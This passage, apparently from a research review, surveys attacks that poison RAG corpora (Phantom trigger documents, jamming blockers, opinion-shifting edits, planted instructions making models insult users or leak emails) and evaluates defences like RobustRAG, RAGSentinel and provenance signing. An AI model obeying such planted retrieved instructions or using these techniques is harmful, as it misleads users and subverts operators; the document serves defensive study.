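Retrieving more texts generally made UniC-RAG more effective, although it had weakened PoisonedRAG. A larger set of retrieved texts is more likely to include one of the 100 planted texts, and any one of them is enough because they all carry the same instruction.

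The choice of retriever made a large difference. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded 91% of the time with Contriever but only 60% to 62% of the time with two versions of DPR. The choice of language model usually mattered less, and GPT-4o produced the link for 84% of questions.

Geng and colleagues also describe an attacker who does not know the users' questions and prepares the texts from a substitute list of questions. They report results only for the listed questions and reworded versions of them. These results show that a few texts can work on many known questions, but not how well the same texts would work on new ones.

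### Any content attached to a likely question

Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use "universal" in a different sense in their study of medical retrieval, *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*. They tested whether an attacker who knows a question can get any content they choose retrieved for it, even unrelated content, by writing the question and adding the content after it.

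The experiments covered 225 combinations of three medical corpora, three retrievers, five question sets and five kinds of planted content. The corpora ranged from about 126,000 textbook passages to 2 million abstracts from PubMed, a public database of biomedical papers. The planted content included invented personal data, invented diagnoses and false passages written for general-knowledge questions. An attempt counted as a success if the planted text was among the top two results. Success rates ranged from 58% to 100% and depended much more on the retriever and the question set than on the planted content.

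Xian and colleagues also tested legal questions, separately from the 225 medical combinations. They used the Australian Open Legal QA dataset, two of the three retrievers, and five kinds of content, two of which were synthetic legal text. The planted texts reached the top two results for 78% to 92% of questions. The experiments measured only retrieval, not how often a model would have repeated the false legal text in an answer.

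The explanation they offer is geometric. Suppose the embedding of a question q is f(q), and the attacker appends some content p. If the embeddings of q and p are nearly at right angles, then adding p moves the embedding by some vector v that is itself nearly at right angles to f(q). The dot product with the question therefore hardly changes:

$$f(q)\cdot f(q\oplus p)\ \approx\ f(q)\cdot\big(f(q)+v\big)\ \approx\ f(q)\cdot f(q)$$

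A small example with two-number vectors shows the effect. Suppose the question is (3, 0), the planted text, which is the question plus a false passage, is (3, 2), and a genuine article on the subject is (1, 2). The question's dot product is 9 with itself, 9 with the planted text and 3 with the genuine article. With cosine similarity, the added passage would lower the planted text's score from 1 to 0.83, but the genuine article would score only 0.45.

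There is a similar gap between questions and real articles, because articles answer questions rather than repeat them. On one set of medical exam questions, Contriever gave an average similarity score of 3.49 when it compared a question with itself, but only 0.98 when it compared a question with the five best passages in the textbook corpus. A planted text can therefore be much less similar to a question than the question is to itself and still rank first.

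This gap also helps explain why the attacker doesn't need to know a question's exact wording. In most cases, the planted texts still reached the top two results about 80% of the time after GPT-4 reworded the questions. In another test, GPT-4 wrote 100 questions of the kind doctors might ask, and texts built around them reached the top two 92% of the time. Xian and colleagues conclude that attackers could easily prepare for real medical questions. The test only partly supports this, because it searched with the same invented questions and did not compare them with what doctors type.

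### Documents that act on a single word

Some attackers want to target every question that mentions a particular name. The Norland builder, trading as Brightwall Homes, might want a legal assistant to stop answering whenever someone mentions the company. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack designed for this purpose. The attacker plants one document that the retriever is meant to fetch for any question containing a chosen word, called the trigger, and for no others.

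Repeating the trigger many times in the document does not work. In their tests, such documents never reached the top five, because a retriever responds to the meaning of the whole question. The attacker instead takes a set of ordinary, unrelated questions and makes a second copy of each with the trigger added. The search then looks for an opening that minimises

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}(p,\,q_j)-\mathrm{Sim}(p,\,q_j\oplus t)\Big]$$

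where p is the planted passage, q_j is an ordinary question, t is the trigger, and Sim compares the embeddings. Suppose that "Can I withhold the last payment?" scores 0.60 against the planted passage and the same question with "Brightwall" added scores 0.85. The difference is −0.25. If the fifth-best clean text scores 0.70 for both questions, the system retrieves the passage only when the user names the company.

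The attacker follows the opening with a command to the model, such as an instruction to reply that it does not know. If the model's training makes it resist the command, the attacker inserts another string between the opening and the command. Finding this string takes a search that needs access to the model's internals.

The main experiments used questions from MS-MARCO and four small open models, with 25 test questions per trigger and three runs. The attack made the models give hostile opinions about Amazon, LeBron James or Xbox 80% to 96% of the time, and they never did so without it. The damage was sometimes limited, because Llama 3 8B often opened with the hostile sentence and then answered the question properly.

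A success rate for refusals means little without the rate before the attack, because the models often declined to answer even when nobody had attacked them. The attack raised Llama 3 8B's refusals of questions about Netflix from 12% to 93%. Gemma 7B already refused 57% of questions about Spotify, and the attack raised this only to 67%.

Phantom depends heavily on knowing the system. Without the extra string, it made GPT-3.5 refuse 51% to 68% of questions and GPT-4 only 11% to 25%, though the paper doesn't report how often either model refuses without the attack. A passage prepared for Contriever reached the top five only 16% of the time on a close variant of that retriever, and never on the retrievers DPR and ANCE. The attack carried over much better to a different corpus, where a passage prepared with MS-MARCO reached the top five every time on Natural Questions. Knowing which retriever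 the system uses therefore seems to matter far more than having a copy of its documents.

Chaudhari and colleagues tried 198 words as triggers and counted roughly half as viable, under a lenient standard that required only that the attack succeed more than once. To work, a trigger has to change a question's embedding enough to separate it from questions without the word. Distinctive names probably do this better than common legal terms such as "contract", though the study did not test legal vocabulary.

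The researchers also attacked NVIDIA's ChatRTX without knowing which retriever it used. One planted file made it disparage Xbox, and another made it print the retrieved emails when a question contained the word "credit". The researchers disclosed the attack to NVIDIA. They gave example outputs but did not measure a success rate, so the demonstrations show that the attack can work on a real product, but not how reliably.

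### Shifting the answers on a whole topic

Many questions have no single right answer. Someone might ask the Norland assistant whether the law should cap the damages that builders pay for late work, whether a cap would lower house prices, or whether it would be unfair to buyers. A builder who wants a cap only needs the assistant to favour his position across the whole group of questions. The assistant does not have to say anything false.

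In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) attack a system this way, starting from a passage that already argues for the attacker's side but ranks poorly. A language model lists the main points that questions on the topic raise, checks which ones the passage neglects, and adds those by replacing words, rewriting sentences and inserting short phrases. The edits may change at most about a fifth of the text and must keep its meaning and stance. They then add a string of ten tokens (words or pieces of words), chosen with a public ranking model to bring the passage closer to all the questions together.

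The attacker can use the public model as a substitute for the system's own retriever. *FlippedRAG* (2025), an earlier attack on opinions, builds a closer substitute by sending questions to the target system, collecting the documents it returns, and training a copy of the retriever on them.

An attack success rate works for questions with one right answer, because the output either contains the attacker's answer or does not. On a disputed question, an answer can shift from supporting a policy to weighing both sides without containing any specific wrong phrase. The answer may also change between runs even if the corpus is unchanged, because the model samples its words partly at random. Gong and colleagues therefore had a language model score each answer as 0 for opposing, 1 for neutral and 2 for supporting. They averaged the absolute change in score after the attack, then subtracted the average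 change that occurs without an attack.

Suppose the builder's opponents want the assistant to argue against a cap. Its answers to four questions score 2, 1, 1 and 0 before the attack and 1, 1, 0 and 0 after it. Two answers moved by one point each, so the average change is 2/4, or 0.5. If a second run with no attack gives 2, 1, 1 and 1, the natural change is 0.25, and the attack accounts for the remaining 0.25.

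The published results are close to this example. Gong and colleagues used more than 80 topics from ProCon.org, a website of arguments for and against public policies. GPT-4o wrote 40 questions on each topic, and the researchers removed near-duplicates. For each topic and side, they edited the five least relevant passages, and the system fetched three passages per question. The average change was 0.49 with Qwen 2.5 and 0.48 with Llama 3.1. Subtracting the natural variation leaves 0.26 and 0.24, compared with 0.09 and 0.10 for an adapted version of PoisonedRAG.

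Roughly half of the headline figure is therefore ordinary variation. An adjusted shift of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the answers moved by one step or that an eighth switched sides, and these would affect readers differently. The score also measures the size of each change but not its direction, so a change away from the attacker's side would count too. In an experiment with human users, Gong and colleagues report that people's positions on the disputed topics shifted by more than 16% after they used the poisoned system. That seems a more direct sign of harm than the score.

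The attack looks weaker in a large collection with more varied questions. In a ranking test on MS-MARCO, the researchers chose the passages that ranked worst among the top 1,000 for a group of questions. The attack moved 79% of them into the top 500 but only 18% into the top 50, even though the attacker had access to the ranking model. A system that fetches three passages would not retrieve any ranked below third.

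### Making the system refuse

An attacker who cannot get a false answer accepted may instead try to prevent the system from answering. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, call this jamming and do it with a single planted text, the blocker document. They suggest that someone might use it to suppress bad reviews or conceal facts during legal document review. For example, a party in a Norland lawsuit could try to make the other side's software report that the disclosed files contain nothing about a certain payment.

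Refusals are harder to check than false answers because they make no claim about the subject. They also look normal, since models often say that they lack information or that a request is unsafe. The blocker must work even when most of the context consists of clean documents that answer the question.

Shafran and colleagues try to make the model refuse to answer by saying that it has too little information, that an answer could encourage harm, or that an answer would be false or misleading. The blocker document begins with the user's question, which gets it retrieved over 97% of the time, followed by text that causes the refusal. The attacker can write that text as a direct instruction, ask another language model to produce it, or find it by trial and error.

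In the trial-and-error method, the attacker starts with 50 exclamation marks. In each round, the attacker picks one position at random, tries 32 replacements there, asks the system the question with each version in the corpus, and keeps the version whose answer is most similar to the desired refusal. The search ends after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if it succeeds or makes no progress. The attacker needs no knowledge of the retriever or the model, and the resulting blocker contains no instruction for a detector to find. But a full search would require editing the document and querying the system about 32,000 times, which an operator could notice.

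This design also assumes that the attacker knows the exact question. Shafran and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to standard questionnaires and products with fixed phrasings, which could include lawyers' contract-review checklists. UniC-RAG extends jamming to a longer list of questions. Its 100 texts, which used three refusal instructions from the jamming study, stopped the system from answering about 85% of 500 HotpotQA questions.

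Models with better scores on standard safety tests were more vulnerable to jamming. Shafran and colleagues say this is partly because the attack exploits a model's readiness to decline unsafe requests. A legal or financial firm that chooses the most cautious model may therefore make this attack easier.

### Unsafe answers from retrieved text

Retrieved text can also make a model produce output it would normally refuse to write. In Phantom, a planted document made Vicuna 7B insult the user in 52% of tests and made Llama 3 8B produce a death threat in 28%. Neither model did so when the document contained the command but not the extra string that overcomes the model's training.

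*RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, a 2025 study by An, Zhang and Dredze, found that a model that is safe on its own can give unsafe answers in a RAG system even when the retrieved documents are safe. Removing poisoned documents therefore would not guarantee safe answers. An operator needs to test the model with retrieval switched on, because a safety test of the model alone can miss the problem.

### Cost, reach and detection

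The table sets out what each attack requires. The results measure different things, so they do not rank the attacks.

| Attack | What the attacker must foresee | Planted or edited texts | Knowledge of the retriever | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniC-RAG, Geng and colleagues | A list of questions, at least in substance | 100 for 500 questions | Full | Malicious link in 68–91% of answers |
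| Medical and legal retrieval, Xian and colleagues | A question, at least in substance | One per question | Can query it and see embeddings | In the top two 58–100% of the time (medical), 78–92% (legal) |
| Phantom, Chaudhari and colleagues | One word | One | Full in the main tests | Hostile opinion in 80–96% of answers |
| Topic-FlipRAG, Gong and colleagues | A topic and its likely questions | Five per topic and side | None, uses a public substitute | Stance shift of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 2 |
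| Jamming, Shafran and colleagues | The exact question | One | None | Retrieved over 97% of the time |

An attack that affects many questions usually requires more from the attacker than an attack on one known question. UniC-RAG and Phantom both need the retriever's parameters, a long search, and an instruction to the model. Topic-FlipRAG avoids these requirements, but its effect is smaller and less certain.

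Wider attacks can also be easier to notice. If hundreds of unrelated questions produce the same link, users will probably report it, and an operator who tests a sample of common questions may find it first. That test would miss Phantom if no question in the sample mentioned the trigger. Phantom's text is easier to spot, because it contains an explicit command and an opening of up to 256 tokens produced by a word-swapping search. Topic-FlipRAG leaves most of a genuine passage intact and contains no command, so a reviewer might see only a one-sided article. Its ten-token string is the most obvious trace. Fact-checking would not help much if the article states nothing false.

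Chunking could defeat some of these attacks by accident. If the software splits a planted document between its opening and its instruction, the retriever may fetch only the opening, which doesn't affect the answer. Chaudhari and colleagues avoid this by keeping the planted passage shorter than one chunk. An outsider would have to guess the chunk size or write a very short text. Phantom openings of 32 tokens failed to reach the top five results 82% of the time, compared with 4% for openings of 128 tokens, so short chunks may limit this attack.

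The experiments do not test a false rule that affects many questions at once, which may be the case that matters most in law. A planted article stating that Norland had cut its time limit to three years could mislead a buyer asking about defects, a supplier asking about an unpaid invoice, and a lawyer drafting a settlement, even if none of them used the words the attacker expected. UniC-RAG, Phantom and jamming impose a fixed output or a refusal, Topic-FlipRAG changes opinions, and the legal test by Xian and colleagues covers only retrieval. A test of the false rule would need questions written by people who had not seen the planted article, and would have to check whether each answer applied the rule, even if it never mentioned three years.

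## Defences against poisoned documents: proofs and comparative tests

Most attacks on RAG systems begin when someone puts a bad document into the corpus, but most defences act only after the retriever has fetched it. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of the 64 attacks begin at the corpus, but only 4 of the 56 defences work there. The survey also counts 31 attacks aimed at questions the attacker does not know in advance, and only 2 defences that address them. These figures cover only the papers selected for the survey, so they indicate where researchers have put their effort and don't measure how well the defences work.

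A defence that acts after retrieval has to check only the few passages fetched for each question, not millions of documents, but deciding which passages to distrust is difficult. Several defences accept the answer that most of the passages support, and some of these have a proof of robustness.

### Reading passages separately and counting votes

RobustRAG, which Chong Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the model answer the question from each passage separately, then combines the answers, for example by keeping the keywords that appear in enough of them. A planted passage can corrupt only the answer based on it. It can't make the model dismiss the other passages as outdated, as a CorruptRAG text does, because the model doesn't read them together.

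This separation makes a proof possible. Suppose a customer in Norland asks how long she has to sue, and the assistant fetches ten passages. When each is read separately, six give the answer "six years", one gives "three years" (perhaps because it concerns another kind of claim), and three give no answer. The builder now plants passages that give "three years". Each takes one of the ten places, and in the worst case for the customer, it replaces a passage that gave "six years".

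| Planted passages | Votes for six years | Votes for three years | No answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 3 | Six years |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Six years |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Six years |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Three years |

If the leading answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, then m planted passages cannot change the result as long as

$$a-m>b+m,\qquad\text{or}\qquad m<\frac{a-b}{2}$$

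In the Norland example, (6 − 1)/2 is 2.5, so no two planted passages can change the answer, however well the builder writes them. The operator still has to assume that the builder got no more than two into the ten, and the vote provides no evidence for that. The proof also assumes the worst case, which may not happen. Each planted passage pushes out the lowest-ranked passage, so if three planted passages replace the three that gave no answer, the original answer still wins by 6 to 4.

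Researchers summarise such proofs as certified accuracy, the share of questions that a system answers correctly and whose answers provably cannot change under a stated number of planted passages. If a system gets 70 of 100 questions right, but only 45 of those answers have a margin wide enough to withstand two planted passages, its certified accuracy against two passages is 45%. The attack success rate could still be low, because an answer without a certificate may survive every attack tried.

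The method takes a lot of computation because the model reads each passage in a separate call. In *TRIS*, a paper on a rival defence, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) counted 31 to 36 model calls per question for their version of RobustRAG. They also point out that reading passages separately lowers accuracy on questions that need facts from several documents, such as the earlier question about the country whose capital is Port Ansel.

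ReliabilityRAG, which Zeyu Shen and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, is a provably robust defence for systems that search the web. The assumed limit on planted passages is harder to justify on the web than in an edited database.

### When the majority is out of date

A majority vote can give the wrong answer to a legal question even when nobody has attacked the system. Suppose the Leeds buyer's solicitor asks about her claim under the Defective Premises Act, and the assistant fetches ten passages. Nine predate the 2022 change and give the time limit as six years, and one gives the new limit of fifteen, so the vote is 9 to 1 for six years. By the formula above, three planted passages could not change that result, so the system's certificate is valid even though the answer is wrong.

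A voting system cannot distinguish the one accurate passage from a CorruptRAG text, which would also claim that the rule has changed. If the operator relaxed the vote so that a single report of a change could win, the Norland builder's false report would win too. The operator could give extra weight to a notice from the official legislation website, but that requires reliable information about where each passage came from, which the vote does not use.

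The problem is likely to recur, because a new amendment often enters a corpus as one document among many that state the old rule. It also affects other defences that rely on the majority, including the one described next.

### A proof that depends on geometry

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) tries to remove planted passages before the answering model reads them. It uses a separate language model as an encoder. The system gives the encoder the question alone and records its internal state as a vector h₀. It then gives the encoder the question with each passage in turn and records h₁, h₂ and so on. The difference δᵢ = hᵢ − h₀ is the shift that passage i causes.

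All the shifts have something in common, because all the passages are about the same subject. The system subtracts the average shift, leaving a residual zᵢ that should reflect how each passage differs from the rest, including which answer it supports. It then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the residuals:

$$c=\underset{x}{\operatorname{argmin}}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert x-z_i\rVert_2$$

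A few extreme vectors can shift an average a lot but have much less effect on this point. The system scores each passage by 1 − cos(zᵢ, c), combines this with a measure of how close the passage is to its nearest neighbours, and drops the passages that score too high. It sends at most half of the passages, rounded up, to the model.

In a simplified example, each vector has two numbers, the first for the topic and the second for the answer. Four honest Norland passages each cause a shift of (3, 1), and a planted one causes a shift of (3, −1). The average shift is (3, 0.6), so the honest residuals are (0, 0.4) and the planted one is (0, −1.6). The geometric median is (0, 0.4), where four of the five residuals lie. The honest passages score 0 and the planted one scores 2, the highest possible value. Real encoders use thousands of numbers, and none is reserved for the answer.

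Quan and colleagues prove that RAGSentinel's filter passes on only honest passages if three assumptions hold, along with some numerical conditions on the size of the gaps. Planted passages must make up less than half of those retrieved, the honest residuals must point in similar directions, and every planted residual must differ from every honest one by at least a fixed amount. The third assumption comes close to assuming that the method works, and Quan and colleagues do not claim that every false document meets it. An operator can count the votes in RobustRAG and see the margin, but nobody can check RAGSentinel's third assumption for a live question without already knowing which passages are planted.

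In experiments with one planted passage among ten, attacks succeeded 3% to 11% of the time with the filter, compared with 24% to 65% without a defence. These ranges cover three small open models, three question sets and three attacks. But the filter also removed useful passages. With no attack, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 78% to 71% on Natural Questions, from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA, and from 86% to 72% on MS-MARCO. Mistral 7B lost much less accuracy.

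With four planted passages among ten, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one. Four is less than half, so the proof's first assumption held, and the failures must have occurred because its other conditions were not met. The proof is therefore of little use for predicting how many planted passages the filter can withstand in practice.

### Looking for signs of poisoning

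Other defences look for something unusual in the planted text or in the model's response to it. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces FilterRAG, which measures the density of relevant words. A planted text tends to pack words related to both the question and the false answer into a short passage. FilterRAG uses a small language model to answer the question from each passage. It then counts the words in the passage that are similar to those in the question or the small model's answer, including repeats, and divides the count by the number of distinct words in the passage.

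Suppose such words occur 12 times in a planted passage with 30 distinct words, giving a density of 0.4. They occur 12 times in a court guide with 90 distinct words, giving 0.13. At its default threshold of 0.2, FilterRAG would remove the planted passage and keep the guide. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, combines density with other measures in a trained classifier.

With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, FilterRAG cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 86% to 3%, close to the 2% measured in the same way with no poisoned texts. Accuracy was 77%, compared with 83% for a clean system. Edemacu and colleagues conclude that the gap from a clean system is at most 0.2%, but their own results show larger losses. Even ML-FilterRAG, the better version, lost about 3 points in the same test and 12 points with LLaMA-3 on HotpotQA.

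The test was also narrow, because the researchers tried only PoisonedRAG and set retrieval to return two clean and two planted texts for each question. In law, a high density could indicate a good source. For example, a one-sentence official answer to "How long do I have to sue for breach of contract?" would repeat most of the question and contain little else.

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) detects poisoned answers using the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, recorded at the last token before it starts to answer. The method trains a neural network to place activations from correct answers close together and far from those behind poisoned answers. For a new answer, the detector finds the most similar of 100 labelled examples and gives the answer the same label.

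The RevPRAG detector caught 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned answers across five models and three question sets. Its false alarm rate was often around 1% but reached 7.5% with one combination of model and retriever. Tan and colleagues also tested open-ended questions, which few studies of poisoning do, and found similar detection rates. RevPRAG needs access to the model's internals, so a law firm that uses a commercial model through an online service could not run it, although the provider could. It flags the answer but does not identify the bad passage or supply a better answer. Its training examples were either correct or poisoned, so the results do not show how it would label an honest mistake based on an old statute.

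TRIS, from September 2026, combines three filters. The first re-embeds the retrieved passages with a second model, sorts them into three clusters, and keeps the largest. The second discards any passage whose first 20 tokens are nearly the same as the question. The third has a language model answer the question from memory and drops passages that strongly contradict this answer, unless they give evidence of a genuine update.

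Bin Munir and colleagues report that, with 50 passages retrieved and five planted, the first two filters cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA, and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. On Natural Questions, the second filter alone cut it to 4%. That filter checks for the copied question at the start of the black-box texts, so it did almost nothing against the white-box attack. The first and third filters together still let 28% of white-box attacks succeed.

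TRIS also needs a large set of passages. When the system retrieved only five, the attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time, because there were too few passages to cluster effectively. Many of the laboratory attacks in the earlier sections were tested with exactly five passages.

The third filter relies on what the model learned in training. Bin Munir and colleagues tested it on ten questions about events after that training, and it abstained on all of them, as intended. It would presumably also abstain on a private contract or an unpublished set of accounts, leaving only the other two filters to screen them. A change in the law is harder to handle because the model may have learned the old rule. The filter then has to judge whether a passage gives evidence of a genuine update, and an attack like ToxicRAG fabricates such evidence.

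### Checking where a document came from

A system that checks provenance can reject the Norland builder's article because of who supplied it, without judging whether it is true. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes this for American government services that answer questions about tax and benefits. The idea comes from software security, where a signature lets users check that a program came from its stated maker and that nobody has changed it since.

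Each document enters the corpus with a record of its source, the time, a hash of its content and a digital signature. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and changing even one character produces a different code. Before computing it, the system strips out invisible characters and hidden layers of text, and it blocks documents in which these make up more than a fifth of the content. The system also gives each source a trust value τ, from 1.0 for federal statutes and regulations to 0.1 for unsigned documents, and multiplies it into the retrieval score:

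$$\mathrm{score}'(q,d)=\mathrm{sim}(q,d)\cdot\tau(d)^{\alpha}$$

The operator chooses α to set how much trust matters. With α at 1, an unsigned article by the builder with similarity 0.85 would score 0.085, while the Norland statute would keep its full 0.81. An official but repealed statute would also keep its full score, because the signature shows who issued a text but not whether it still applies.

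Signatures do not stop an insider who holds a valid key. RAGShield therefore compares each new document with the trusted ones and flags it if it is similar to one of them but not nearly identical, or if too few existing documents resemble it. Both checks compare the documents' embeddings, not the claims themselves. A genuine amendment could trigger both, because it would resemble the old rule without matching it and might at first have no supporting documents. Patil argues that real policy changes usually appear in several documents at once, which may be true of changes by federal agencies but not of a new court ruling.

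In a test with 500 Wikipedia passages, 63 attack documents and 200 questions, no attack succeeded against the full system, whereas attacks succeeded 8% to 13% of the time without a defence. Signatures alone stopped outsiders but had no effect on insiders with valid keys. Patil then had an insider change one number in each of 20 documents already in the corpus. This attack succeeded 17.5% of the time, because the system checked only new documents and the altered ones were almost identical to the originals. Storing a hash of every document and checking it regularly would reveal such changes, although someone authorised to approve new versions could still approve a false one. The experiment used simulated signatures and simplified versions of rival defences, so it is better evidence for the design than for a working product.

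Patil also offers a proof that the attack success rate is at most (1 − p) times the undefended rate, where p is the share of documents with valid signatures. If 95% of the corpus is signed and an attack normally succeeds 90% of the time, the bound is 4.5%. The bound doesn't seem to follow, because an attacker who can add one unsigned text about Norland's time limit may get it retrieved however many signed documents the corpus holds on other subjects. The argument holds when p is 1 and the system rejects everything unsigned. An edited statute database could adopt that rule, but a firm that has to load its opponent's documents could not.

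### Tracing the planted text

After a wrong answer, an operator needs to find and remove the document responsible before it misleads someone else. RAGForensics, a 2025 method, starts with an answer a user doubts and uses a language model to look for the texts that support it. In *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it for comparison and found it detected 85% to 99% of the attacks in their tests.

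Their own system, TRACE, looks for the attacker's answer before the user sees anything. For each retrieved passage, it measures how strongly each token affects the probability that the model will begin its reply with a set phrase such as "Yes, the answer is:". If the same influential words turn up in several passages, the system runs a second check on them and may raise an alarm. In Norland, four planted passages that all say "three years" would make "three" stand out.

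At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected over 90% of PoisonedRAG attacks in nearly all tests, and it usually identified the false answer too. A more balanced setting detected 88% on average but gave false alarms on 13% of clean questions. Clean passages often agree with each other, and TRACE cannot distinguish this from agreement among poisoned passages. On 17 questions chosen because at least three clean passages supported the right answer, the false alarm rate was 39%. TRACE may therefore be more likely to flag a settled rule of law, which many sources repeat, than an obscure one.

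Chen and colleagues also warn that false alarms will outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers are poisoned. At the balanced setting, TRACE would catch about 9 of them and raise roughly 1,300 false alarms. Tan and colleagues report a 98% detection rate and 1% false alarms for RevPRAG, but even a detector with those rates would raise about 100 false alarms while catching about 10 attacks. An operator could review the flagged answers but could not sensibly block them all.

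Tracing a document also doesn't identify who has already relied on it. That requires a log of which passages informed each answer. RAGShield keeps such a log, and a law firm would need something similar to know which clients to contact.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows about a defence will design the attack to evade it. The table shows which of these defences researchers have tested against such an adaptive attacker.

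| Defence | Signal | What the adaptive attacker knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGSentinel, Quan and colleagues | Shift in an encoder's internal state | The design, but not the encoder's outputs | Attack success up from 8% to 11% in one HotpotQA example |
| FilterRAG, Edemacu and colleagues | Density of words from the question and answer | Not tested | None |
| RevPRAG, Tan and colleagues | The model's activations | Not tested | None |
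| TRIS, Bin Munir and colleagues | Clusters, repeated questions, contradiction of the model's memory | The design, but not the second embedding model or thresholds | 32% success with two filters, 15% with three, on Natural Questions |
| RAGShield, Patil | Signatures and similarity to trusted documents | The design, with valid signing keys | 0% for new documents |
| TRACE, Chen and colleagues | Influential words that recur across passages | Not tested | None |

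The TRIS result shows that attackers can adapt with little effort. Bin Munir and colleagues reworded the question at the start of each planted text instead of copying it. Nearly all the planted texts still reached the top 50, but the second filter no longer detected them. On Natural Questions, the first two filters then cut the attack's success rate only from 45% to 32%. The third filter lowered it to 15% and raised accuracy, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. They did not test an attacker who also knows which second embedding model the system uses.

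RAGSentinel has a similar gap. The attackers it faced knew every step of the method but could not use the encoder, and Quan and colleagues acknowledge that defending against an attacker who can use it remains an open problem. The encoder in their main tests, BGE-M3, is public, so an attacker who guessed which encoder the operator used could test drafts on their own computer until the encoder placed one among the honest passages.

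The untested defences also have apparent weaknesses. Edemacu and colleagues found that when FilterRAG counted only exact word matches, PoisonedRAG's success rate on MS-MARCO with GPT-4 rose from 9% to 26%, and they note that synonyms could evade such a filter. The default version recognises similar words, but an attacker could still lower the density of matching words by adding ordinary sentences. TRACE depends on repetition, so it was not designed to detect attacks that use only one text, such as AuthChain and CorruptRAG.

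An attacker may not need to know what the defence is. *RIPRAG* (Xi, Lv and colleagues, Findings of ACL 2026) trains a small language model to write planted documents by trial and error. The attacker inserts a document, asks the target system the question, and checks whether it gives the false answer. The small model earns a reward if it does. It also earns one for a document that resembles the question and contains the false answer, so it can learn even while every attack is failing. Through this training, the model learns to get past any filter between the corpus and the answer. Xi and colleagues attacked systems with and without dedicated defences, and conclude that weaknesses are common in current defences.

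Xi and colleagues also tested a more complex retriever, which merges the rankings from two embedding models and then reranks them. With one planted document on Natural Questions, this made little difference to PoisonedRAG, which succeeded 26% to 46% of the time with the simple retriever and 23% to 39% with the complex one. RIPRAG succeeded 38% to 89% of the time with the simple retriever and 52% to 94% with the complex one, but its success rate rose with two of the four models and fell with the other two. These results give little reason to rely on the complex retriever as a defence.

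Training the attack requires repeated access to both the corpus and the assistant. The Norland builder could not keep uploading new versions of an article to a court's files, but he could keep posting them on a public website that the assistant indexes. An operator could slow this attack by limiting how quickly new documents take effect, but the assistant would then also be slower to pick up changes in the law.

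### What happens when other researchers test the defences

Defences often perform differently when other researchers test them. The table shows four results for RobustRAG against PoisonedRAG on HotpotQA, all from papers that propose a competing defence.

| Test | Passages retrieved | Attack success | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quan and colleagues, Mistral 7B, 100 questions | 10, with 1 planted | 30% | 57% |
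| Bin Munir and colleagues, majority setting, 100 questions | 50, with 5 planted | 1% | 5% |
| Bin Munir and colleagues, same setting, 30 questions | 50, with 5 planted | 13% | 53% |
| Bin Munir and colleagues, tuned setting, 30 questions | 50, with 5 planted | 3% | 67% |

In the second row, RobustRAG blocks the attack by answering almost nothing correctly. In the third row, it does better than TRIS, which had 14% attack success and 58% accuracy in its main test. Bin Munir and colleagues could not explain why these two rows differ so much. They also used a simplified version of RobustRAG's keyword step, so none of the three rows tests the original method exactly.

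Bin Munir and colleagues made a similar correction for TrustRAG, an earlier defence that scores passages for trustworthiness. In their main comparison, they had switched off its optional language-model check. With the check on, an adaptive attack succeeded 30% of the time against TrustRAG and 33% against TRIS, a difference of one question out of 30. They therefore withdrew their claim that TRIS resists adaptive attacks better. Few papers report results that weaken their own case this openly. Readers should be cautious about comparisons in which only the new defence has been carefully tuned.

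A benchmark can reduce this problem by testing many methods in the same way. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAG Security Bench, which covers 13 attacks and 7 defences. Defences that change the prompt or the retrieval process helped against attacks that make a system refuse to answer, but gave little protection against attacks that plant a specific wrong answer. Methods for detecting poisoned texts had almost no effect on most attacks. Combining detection with other changes worked best, but still gave only partial protection.

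The finding on detection conflicts with the high detection rates that Tan and colleagues, among others, report for their own methods. One likely reason is that a detector works best on the kind of attack it was designed for. ML-FilterRAG, for instance, was trained on texts that GPT-4o wrote to imitate the PoisonedRAG texts in the test. The benchmark predates RAGSentinel and TRIS, so it doesn't show how well they work.

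Not every attack performed as well as in its original tests, either. Phantom's planted document was never retrieved in the benchmark's tests on the five standard question sets, so its success rate was zero. Phantom's original tests, which matched the document closely to the retriever, had much higher success rates.

The SafeRAG benchmark sets four attack tasks that test whether bad content can get past a system's safeguards. Chen and colleagues list it among the benchmarks that found substantial weaknesses in current defences. Another benchmark, PoisonArena, studies several attackers who compete over the same question. Competition between attackers does not necessarily protect the correct answer. In the Norland vote, suppose one attacker plants two passages for three years and another plants two for ten years, and all four displace passages that said six. Three years then leads with three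 votes, while six and ten have two each. Each attacker stayed within the limit of two, but the certificate covers only two planted passages in total.

The most useful finding in RAG Security Bench may be that poisoning succeeds less often when the corpus contains more texts with the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues expanded each question set with such texts. In the medium-sized expansion, the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG fell from 62% to 11% on Natural Questions and from 81% to 20% on HotpotQA. The planted texts had to compete with many more correct ones for a place in the results, and even when some got through, the results contained more support for the right answer.

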